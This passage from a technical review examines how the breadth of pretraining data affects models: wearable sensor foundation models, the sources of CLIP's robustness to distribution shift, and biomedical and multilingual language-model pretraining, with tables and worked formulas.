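The competing networks had no pretraining, so these results show the value of pretraining but not that combining ECG, PPG and text is better than pretraining on 12-lead ECGs alone. Gu and colleagues also tested CSFM with 12, 6, 2 or 1 leads, and with ECG, PPG or both. These tests show how flexible the model is in use, but they don't vary the pretraining data. Isolating the effect of breadth would require a second CSFM with the same architecture and amount of data, pretrained on one type of signal.

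### How far a wrist accelerometer can go

Xu, Anand and colleagues pretrained models on one source, wrist accelerometer recordings from about 14,700 participants in NHANES, an American health survey, and tested them on activities, symptoms and diseases. Many of the test datasets have no wrist sensor. The AUROC scores below (out of 100) come from linear probes of the pretrained models and from networks trained from scratch. Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person briefly can't move their feet.

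| Dataset | Sensor location | Best from scratch | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoGTurning (freezing of gait) | Shin | 63.6 | 91.6 |
| Daphnet (freezing of gait) | Hip, leg, ankle | 87.6 | 95.0 |
| MHEALTH (activities) | Arm, chest, ankle | 93.8 | 98.2 |
| RecoFit (exercises) | Arm | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| HAR70+ (activities) | Chest, leg | 96.6 | 95.9 |
| CAPTURE-24 (activities) | Wrist | 92.9 | 92.3 |

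Pretraining on wrist data helped most with freezing of gait, even though the sensors there were on the legs or hips. It didn't help in the last two rows, although one of them, CAPTURE-24, is the only dataset here recorded at the wrist. CAPTURE-24 also has by far the most labelled windows, about 215,000 for training, so a network trained from scratch had plenty of data. With fine-tuning, the best pretrained model was slightly ahead on those two datasets. The table slightly overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the last column takes the best of eight methods and the column before it the best of two.

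The weights pretrained on wrist data were also a useful starting point for other sensors. When a dataset had several sensors or body locations, Xu, Anand and colleagues gave each signal its own copy of the wrist encoder and joined the outputs. This worked better than using one signal or training the same arrangement from scratch. But they never pretrained on several body locations, so their results don't show whether that would have worked better.

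They did test whether more people and more recordings helped, using wrist data from about 100,000 people in UK Biobank. Pretraining on more people, or on more recordings from each person, improved predictions of osteoporosis and osteoarthritis. Adding UK Biobank data to NHANES gave a further modest gain. The team interprets this as a benefit of diversity, but the disease tests also used UK Biobank, so the added data were in-domain. The NHANES recordings have 20 readings per second on three axes, while the UK Biobank recordings have one magnitude every five seconds.

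With the data held fixed, increasing one model from about 10 million to 100 million parameters barely changed its linear-probe results and slightly worsened its fine-tuned results. SensorFM's results are compatible with this, because it performed best when model size and data increased together. With data from only 5,000 people, its largest version overfitted and the team had to stop training early.

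### Predicting disease from step counts

A step counter records even less than an accelerometer. In *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026) pretrained StepFM on 141 million minutes of step counts, equal to one week from each of 14,000 people. To compare it with NormWear, a model built for PPG, ECG, brain signals, skin conductance and motion, they trained linear probes on both models to detect 21 health conditions.

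StepFM's average AUROC was 0.732, compared with 0.708 for NormWear and 0.595 for Pulse-PPG. StepFM scored highest on 20 of the 21 conditions, and NormWear was slightly ahead on angina (0.7565 to 0.7524).

The comparison favours StepFM because all the models seem to have received step counts, which NormWear and Pulse-PPG were not built for. A model of pulse waves is unlikely to do well on such data. NormWear's lead over Pulse-PPG suggests that its broader training helped it handle an unfamiliar signal, but the two models also differ in architecture and method.

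Narrow pretraining wasn't enough on its own, either. Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on hand-designed features of the step counts, such as daily totals and the regularity of a person's routine. It averaged 0.707, almost the same as NormWear. A basic version of StepFM, which only learned to predict the next hour's steps, scored 0.701. The improvement came from changes to the design:

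- finer categories for low step counts, along with the time of day and day of the week, raised the score to 0.710;
- adding the minute-by-minute pattern within each hour raised it to 0.728;
- training the model to match statistics such as daily activity and time spent sitting raised it to 0.732.

An hour of housework and a half-hour jog can produce the same number of steps, which may be why the pattern within the hour helped most.

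### General time-series models on pulse signals

Some models learn from many kinds of time series, including weather, traffic, electricity use and finance. Kataria and colleagues compared four of these general models with models specialized for PPG and with conventional methods trained separately for each task. The tasks ranged from detecting an irregular heartbeat to estimating cholesterol.

The specialist models did best overall across 23 evaluations with full fine-tuning, but their advantage depended on the task, and general models remained competitive on several. On some clinical measurements, every pretrained model did worse than conventional methods, whose inputs included 37 simple features such as the average time between beats and the width of the pulse.

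The team then tested two general models, MOMENT and Chronos-2, and two PPG specialists in more detail on 51 tasks. Specialist pretraining helped mainly when the encoder stayed frozen, and on quantities that directly affect the waveform, such as heart rhythm and vital signs. Fine-tuning the whole model narrowed the gap between specialists and general models. The largest version of a model was the best choice in only about a third of cases.

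Kataria and colleagues also pretrained the MOMENT and Chronos-2 architectures on PPG, starting from either random weights or the general model's weights. The general weights gave better results early in training, but their advantage shrank as PPG pretraining continued. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that started from multilingual weights.

The early benefit didn't depend on good features. MOMENT's general weights, when frozen, did no better on PPG tasks than random weights, within statistical error, yet they gave PPG pretraining about as much of a head start as Chronos-2's weights did. General pretraining can therefore make a network easier to train on a new signal even if its frozen features for that signal are no better than random, and a linear probe would not detect this benefit.

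The tasks on which a general model did best before any PPG pretraining tended to be the ones that gained most from its weights early in that pretraining. A developer who can do only a short pretraining run can therefore quickly test the general model on each task beforehand to estimate where its weights will help.

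## Web images: where the robustness of CLIP comes from

Most of the generalist models compared so far learned from web images, which include drawings, logos and adverts as well as photographs. CLIP, the best-studied of these models, was unusually robust when it appeared, and researchers have since retrained it on many datasets to find out why.

### How CLIP learns

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects wouldn't dominate.

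They first tried training a model to predict each caption word for word. This was inefficient, because many different captions can suit the same picture. CLIP only has to work out which caption in a batch belongs to which image, and in an early comparison this was about 12 times as efficient for learning to recognise ImageNet classes. Each training step works like this:

1. The software draws a batch of N = 32,768 images with their captions.
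2. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, about 1.07 billion values in all. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of true pairs and lower the rest.

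Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j, divided by a number τ called the temperature. The loss for choosing the right caption for each image is

L_image = −(1/N) × Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

L_text is the same calculation for choosing the right image for each caption, and CLIP minimises the average of the two. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the others. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the correct caption gets a probability of 77% and adds 0.26 to the sum. At 0.01, the lowest temperature allowed, the same similarities give it a probability above 99.99%. Training adjusts the temperature along with the encoders.

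After pretraining, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled images.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

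The usual robustness tests for such models contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet but in different images:

- ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure with new photographs;
- ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles;
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified;
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches;
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures.

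Comparing models by their accuracy on these tests can be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

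Their solution was to work out how accurate an ordinary model would be on the shifted images. They plotted 78 standard ImageNet models by their accuracy on both kinds of image, after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the points lay close to a straight line, and for ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line:

ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_ordinary)

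Here β(acc_ordinary) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that ordinary accuracy. Suppose the line passes through one model that scores 60% on ordinary images and 40% on shifted ones, and another that scores 80% and 60%. For a model that scores 70% on ordinary images, the line predicts 49% on shifted ones. If the model actually scores 62% on them, its effective robustness is 13 points. A model that scores 90% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones is more accurate on both tests, but the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 74.6%, so its effective robustness is only 0.4 points.

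Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness didn't raise models above the line on real photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it didn't help reliably. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

CLIP's effective robustness was much larger. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images by up to 75%, averaged over seven shifted test sets.

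This result depends partly on the choice of ordinary images. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) report in *Interpreting CLIP* that when Shi and colleagues used Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet as the ordinary test, no model was significantly more robust than the others. The experiments below all use ImageNet or a particular application as the reference, so they explain only why CLIP lies above the line for that reference.

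### Testing the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the captions, the wording of the class descriptions, the contrastive loss, and the choice of training images. (Radford and colleagues had already found that the architecture made little difference.)

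Earlier experiments had mostly ruled out dataset size as the source of CLIP's robustness. When researchers trained models on random subsets of a dataset, accuracy on ordinary and shifted images fell together, and the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. More images of the same kind therefore make a model more accurate without giving it effective robustness.

To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the recovered text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from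 400 million captions, improved the new model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

These models reached only about 32% accuracy on ImageNet with the best captions and 49% with labels. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP robust. They took an encoder pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

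The wording of the class descriptions had little effect either. The team tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and templates, some with random words around the name. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are no worse on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

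Finally, Fang and colleagues tested several contrastive methods with ImageNet as the pretraining data. None produced much effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the choice of training images. Models trained on YFCC consistently had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a language model. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use a huge range of web images without labeling them.

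Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to YFCC's greater diversity, but their experiments compare only two sources of images. YFCC may also contain more images that resemble the shifted test sets, which could explain the difference.

### Why mixing sources didn't combine their strengths

If diversity itself makes CLIP robust, combining data from several websites should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this by training CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million images from each:

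- YFCC, from Flickr;
- LAION, from web pages of all kinds;
- Conceptual Captions, also from web pages;
- RedCaps, from 350 selected Reddit forums;
- Shutterstock, a seller of stock images;
- WIT, from Wikipedia.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on renditions. On ImageNetV2, all six sources fell on the same line.

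Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images together. The mixture's line lay between the lines for 15 million YFCC images and 15 million LAION images. Using all 30 million images gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture. When the team changed the proportions in steps, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. On each test, the mixture was less robust than the better of its two sources.

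They explain this with a simple mathematical model. Each image is a list of numbers x that belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1:

x = y × θ + noise

The direction θ describes which features distinguish the classes, and it can differ between datasets. A linear classifier learns roughly the θ of its training data. The probit function converts a test accuracy into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the model's shifted accuracy is its ordinary accuracy multiplied by

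slope = [r_2 × cos(θ_2, θ)] / [r_1 × cos(θ_1, θ)]

where θ_1 and θ_2 are the directions for the ordinary and shifted tests, r_1 and r_2 are their signal-to-noise ratios, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The amount of training data and the details of the training method cancel out. This would explain why both usually move models along a line without lifting them above it.

For example, suppose there are two features, shape and texture. Both help with photographs, so θ_1 = (1, 1), but only shape helps with sketches, so θ_2 = (1, 0). If the noise is the same in both tests, the slope is the share of the classifier's weight on shape.

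| Training data | Weight on shape and texture | Slope | Accuracy on sketches when accuracy on photographs is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (1, 3) | 0.25 | 60% |
| Source B | (3, 1) | 0.75 | 77% |
| Half of each | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 69% |

Training on both sources averages their directions, so the slope always falls between the two originals.

Breadth could also help by revealing a more reliable feature, but this model can only average two directions, so it could never switch to a new one. In the earlier microscope example, data from a second device showed that the ratio of two channels was more reliable than brightness. A deep network could switch to a feature like that, but the CLIP experiments gave no sign of it. Averaging the outputs of two models trained on separate sources also gave the same line as one model trained on both, so CLIP seems to have learned from each source separately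 and little from the contrast between them.

The result is about effective robustness on one test at a time. A developer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect might still choose a mixture, because it scores better than the worst source on each test. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend testing each source separately and using more of the better ones. Their mathematical model also predicts that using an already robust model to filter a noisy source improves that source. LAION did something similar when it used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly.

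### What remains after fine-tuning

Most of the results above are for zero-shot models, but many developers have labeled data and want to train on it. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet images but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, so this change removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, effective robustness fell less and remained substantial for almost every pretraining dataset.

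They also looked for signs of robustness inside the encoders. In most of the robust zero-shot models, a few of the numbers in each representation were far larger than the rest. These outliers were absent from models trained only on ImageNet, with or without captions, and they disappeared after fine-tuning. Finding them could help someone judge the robustness of a model whose training data are secret, but their absence is less informative because the fine-tuned models lacked them and were still fairly robust.

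Fine-tuning on a new task is closer to how developers use most of the models in earlier sections. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks on about 130,000 images from iWildCam, a dataset of photos of 182 animal species taken by motion-triggered cameras. They tested the networks on images taken by the same cameras on different days, and on images from cameras in other places, where the background, lighting and mix of species differ.

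Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much more robust to the change of camera than networks trained from scratch. To find out why, the team changed one property of the pretraining data at a time:

| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Lower, but 25,000 images still helped and 5,000 did not |
| 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones | Slightly lower |
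| Objects only instead of animals only | About the same |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | About the same |
| A third as many subtypes within each class | About the same |
| iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, instead of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |

Variety of subject matter therefore made almost no difference once the number of images was fixed. Similarity to the task also made almost no difference to robustness. Pretraining on furniture and vehicles made models as robust as pretraining on animals did, although the animal images gave slightly higher scores overall.

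Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on YFCC-15M, on 15 million LAION images and on OpenAI's 400 million pairs. The models' scores varied with the source, but all the models stayed on the line for ImageNet pretraining. The choice of source, which had a large effect on zero-shot robustness, did not affect robustness after fine-tuning. The team calls this experiment preliminary.

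The effect of quantity is consistent with the earlier finding that dataset size doesn't change effective robustness, because the earlier experiments varied the only data a model learned from, while these varied the data used before fine-tuning. A network pretrained on 5,000 images is probably close to one that starts from scratch, so it ends up on the same lower line. The benefit also seems to level off, since OpenAI's dataset, about 300 times the size of ImageNet, gave no further gain in robustness.

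iWildCam may be unusual. Ramanujan and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found the largest benefit from ImageNet pretraining there. On fMoW, a set of satellite images, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fall on the same line after fine-tuning.

### The coverage objection

Broad data might help simply because it already contains the test conditions, rather than because it produces better representations. ImageNet has few sketches, so a sketch is a new kind of image for a model trained on it, while a web collection has millions of them. If so, CLIP's success on sketches is ordinary in-domain performance.

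Radford and colleagues raised this objection themselves. CLIP reads printed text well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy dataset on which a linear classifier trained on raw pixels does better. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to address the underlying weakness of deep learning and instead relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

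Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of the test images also appeared in CLIP's training data. This overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so it does not explain CLIP's robustness.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed close matches as well as copies from a set of 200 million LAION images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on sketches after retraining fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet images, for which the usual line predicts about 14% on sketches, so it still had about 31 points of effective robustness.

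The experiment left many other sketches in the training set. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs, but a sketch of a teapot could stay. The model could still learn what sketches look like in general and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed renditions altogether. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, according to whether fine texture was present. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images to sort the whole collection, and used others to set the threshold so that about 98% of the images placed in each group belonged there. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that the data left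 after the 2023 experiment still included at least 11 million renditions.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. Some of the standard tests mix photographs and renditions, so the table gives average accuracy on cleaned versions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
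| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random images, but slightly more accurate on photographs. On the original tests, accuracy fell from 40.66% to 21.98%. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the team expects a similar loss with larger sets.

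Removing the renditions also removed the ambiguous images, such as collages, which could have been useful in other ways. But their loss wasn't the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because the two mixed sets restored it with only clear photographs and clear renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Swapping in images from another domain rarely brings such a large gain for such a small loss, but here the test included that domain.

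A model already trained on many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy at recognising renditions than a model trained on few photographs. But adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

Fang and colleagues were right that the training images determine CLIP's robustness, but its robustness to sketches and paintings seems to depend mainly on whether those images include sketches and paintings. This could also explain why the sources that Nguyen and colleagues compared did well on different tests. Shutterstock, for example, may have been best for sketches because it sells illustrations as well as photographs. If so, mixing it with another source would dilute the relevant images, and we would expect an intermediate result.

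Coverage may not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, which all consist of photographs, CLIP trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on random LAION images. Renditions in the training data were therefore not responsible for its robustness on these test sets. The web photographs could still include many objects at odd angles, like those in ObjectNet, but this is harder to test because "unusual photographs" have no clear boundary that a classifier could learn.

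### Other distortions and newer encoders

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models on naturally collected images, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

Models trained on captioned web images can also differ widely in robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared zero-shot CLIP with two similar models from Google, ALIGN and SigLIP, on images from six areas of use, adding distortions typical of each area. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images, but slight noise reduced its accuracy in recognising people almost to chance. CLIP had the lowest average error under distortion in all six areas, although SigLIP lost less of its clean accuracy than CLIP did in medical diagnosis and in checking manufactured goods. Training on a large web dataset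 evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to noise, and accuracy on clean images isn't a reliable guide to which models are robust.

Newer encoders support the finding that captions aren't necessary. *DINOv3* reports that its model, which learned from images alone, improved on DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R and sketches, it roughly equalled SigLIP 2 and PE, two leading models trained with captions. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, it beat SigLIP 2 and came close behind PE. Of the models compared, it was also the most robust to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

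These scores don't answer the coverage question, because DINOv3's web collection is so large that it probably contains many drawings. Retraining the encoder without drawings, as was done with CLIP in the 2024 experiment, would show how much of its accuracy on renditions comes from photographs.

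## Text: broad corpora, specialist corpora and many languages

A collection of text can be broad in source, subject matter or language, though device shift isn't an issue because text doesn't come from sensors. For example, a team building software to read medical papers could pretrain a model on medical papers alone, on general text alone, or on general text first and medical papers afterwards. Broad pretraining followed by in-domain pretraining usually did best in the driving and household experiments, but the evidence from text is more mixed.

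### Two results from 2020

BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by predicting the 15% of word fragments hidden in each passage. Most specialist models of the time started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining on specialist text.

Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, questioned whether it was useful to start with pretraining on general text. They pretrained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They then fine-tuned it and several earlier models on 13 datasets for tasks such as finding drug names and answering questions about papers. The score below is an average over six types of task.

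| Model | Starting weights | Source of vocabulary | Pretraining text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random | Wikipedia and books | 3.3 billion words of the same | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa | Random | Web | 160 GB, ten times as much as BERT | 76.5 |
| SciBERT | Random | Scientific papers | 3.2 billion words of biomedicine and computer science | 78.9 |
| BioBERT | BERT | Wikipedia and books | 4.5 billion words of biomedicine | 80.3 |
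| PubMedBERT | Random | PubMed | 3.1 billion words of biomedicine | 81.2 |

RoBERTa was pretrained on by far the most text but scored about the same as BERT. PubMedBERT scored highest, although more than half of its lead over BioBERT comes from one dataset with only 20 test examples.

A model's vocabulary is the list of fragments it can split its input into. Words that are common in the text used to build the vocabulary get their own entry, and rarer words are split into several fragments. BERT's vocabulary splits "naloxone", a drug for opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", while PubMedBERT's includes the whole word. In one dataset of drug names, the average input was 36 fragments long with BERT's vocabulary and 28 with PubMedBERT's.

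BioBERT started with BERT's weights and vocabulary, and either could explain why it scored lower. Gu and colleagues therefore trained two more versions with the PubMed vocabulary. The first row below is BioBERT and the last is PubMedBERT.

| Pretraining text | Vocabulary | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then PubMed | General | Full | 80.34 |
| General, then PubMed | PubMed | Full | 80.03 |
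| PubMed only | PubMed | Half | 80.23 |
| PubMed only | PubMed | Full | 81.16 |

The second and third rows show that spending half of the compute on general text first was no better than leaving that half out. The vocabulary alone doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the first two rows are almost equal. Spending all of the compute on PubMed added 0.9 points, but nearly three quarters of the gain comes from one question-answering dataset with 140 test questions. The firmest conclusion is that general text didn't help when biomedical text was plentiful.

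More biomedical text didn't help much either. Adding full-length papers increased the collection from 3.2 to 16.8 billion words but lowered the score slightly, to 81.0. Training on it for 60% longer raised the score to 81.5.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't Stop Pretraining* that it helps to continue pretraining a general model on specialist text. They trained RoBERTa for one pass through one of four collections (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews), each containing between 2 and 8 billion word fragments. As a control, they also tested each task with a model that they had further pretrained on an unrelated collection.

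| Task | RoBERTa | Continued on related text | Continued on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Reasons for citing a paper | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science abstracts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
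| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Opinions in film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on related text improved results on seven of the eight tasks. It helped most in computer science, whose vocabulary overlaps little with RoBERTa's original training text. Training on unrelated text usually made the model worse, so the gains didn't come just from more training. The largest differences are the least certain, because the citation task has 139 test examples and the partisan news task has only 65.

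The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Gururangan and colleagues showed that general text followed by specialist text is better than general text alone. They didn't train a model on specialist text alone, the option that did best in the PubMedBERT study.

Continuing to pretrain RoBERTa on only the unlabelled training examples for each task took much less compute than continuing on billions of tokens from the wider domain, and it worked better on five of the eight tasks.

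### When a small specialist corpus is enough

PubMedBERT was pretrained on about as many words as BERT. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, tested how well specialist pretraining works with far less text. They pretrained two models on each of seven collections, one starting from random weights and the other from BERT's weights. The collections ranged from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of online comments. They tested the models with linear probes trained on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples.

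The table gives scores averaged over those numbers of labels, for the longest pretraining run on each collection. The first two rows show accuracy and the third shows F1.

| Task | Words in collection | Specialist text only | BERT | BERT, then specialist text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in film reviews | 18 million | 84.1 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Opinions in tweets | 21 million | 71.9 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
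| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 11 million | 50.5 | 50.1 | 54.7 |

The specialist models matched or beat BERT with 150 to 300 times less text, except on the collection of short questions, which was apparently too small. The model trained on film reviews scored only 61.7 after 40 passes through them, far below BERT, and needed 80 passes to reach 84.1.

Combining general and specialist text clearly worked best here, unlike in the PubMedBERT study. The amount of specialist text probably explains the difference. General text can teach a model much of English grammar and common vocabulary, which it could easily learn from 3 billion words of abstracts but not from 18 million words of film reviews.

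These specialist collections were unusually well matched to their tasks, since each one consisted of the text from the task's own dataset, without the test examples. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni tested the models on tasks from other collections, pretraining on specialist text sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. To predict which would happen, they measured how much of the target text's wording also occurs in the pretraining collection:

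coverage = (distinct word sequences found in both) / (distinct word sequences in the target text)

Coverage is the fraction of distinct short sequences in the target text that also occur in the collection, so 600 out of 1,000 gives a coverage of 0.6. Among models that continued from BERT, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the change in probe scores. A developer can calculate coverage before pretraining, but it was tested here only on models the size of BERT.

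### Why languages compete

Adding languages is another way to broaden a model's training text. Training on one language can improve performance on related ones, especially those with little text. But a model has a fixed number of parameters in which to store every language's words and grammar. The effective-data rule has no term for this competition for parameters, which can also arise between text and images.

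In experiments for their model XLM-R, reported in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues pretrained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages. They tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, particularly for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality".

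Making the model wider let it do as well with 30 languages as the original did with 7, but an even wider model with 100 languages still did worse. Part of the problem was that all the languages shared a vocabulary of 150,000 fragments, so adding languages left fewer entries for each. In another test with 100 languages, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 fragments raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the rest of the model had to shrink to keep the number of parameters constant.

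Languages also compete for training time. If a model sees each language in proportion to its available text, it rarely sees the small ones. XLM-R instead used proportions based on

share ∝ (amount of text)^0.3

With this rule, a language that has 1,000 times as much text as another appears only about 8 times as often. A higher exponent improved results for English and French and worsened them for Swahili and Urdu.

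Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages to measure how the languages affect each other. They compared how much text these models needed to reach a given loss with how much a model trained on one language needed. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs with the same script interfered less than pairs with different scripts, probably because they can share vocabulary entries. Often one language helped the other but was not helped in return, unless the two shared both a script and a language family. Languages interfered less with each other in larger models.

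### How much larger a multilingual model must be

From models with up to 8 billion parameters and 50 languages, Longpre and colleagues derived a formula for the loss on each language:

L = L_∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity. Its exponent φ is 0.11, so this loss grows as languages are added. The third term is the loss due to limited text. Its exponent ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text when the model trains on more languages.

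Suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by r and wants to keep the loss on each one the same. The cheapest way is to restore each term to its old value. For the capacity term, this means

A × (rK)^φ / N_new^α = A × K^φ / N^α, so N_new / N = r^(φ/α)

Applying the same steps to the third term gives D_new / D = r^(ψ/β). With the fitted values, covering four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total text.

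For example, suppose a model with 1 billion parameters learned 10 languages from 100 billion tokens, or 10 billion per language. To cover 40 languages equally well, it would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, or about 6.9 billion per language. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8. Training four separate models with 10 languages each would take 4 times the original compute and produce 4 billion parameters to store. By this formula, a combined model that is large enough to cover all 40 languages takes slightly less compute to train than the four separate models and has far fewer parameters in total.

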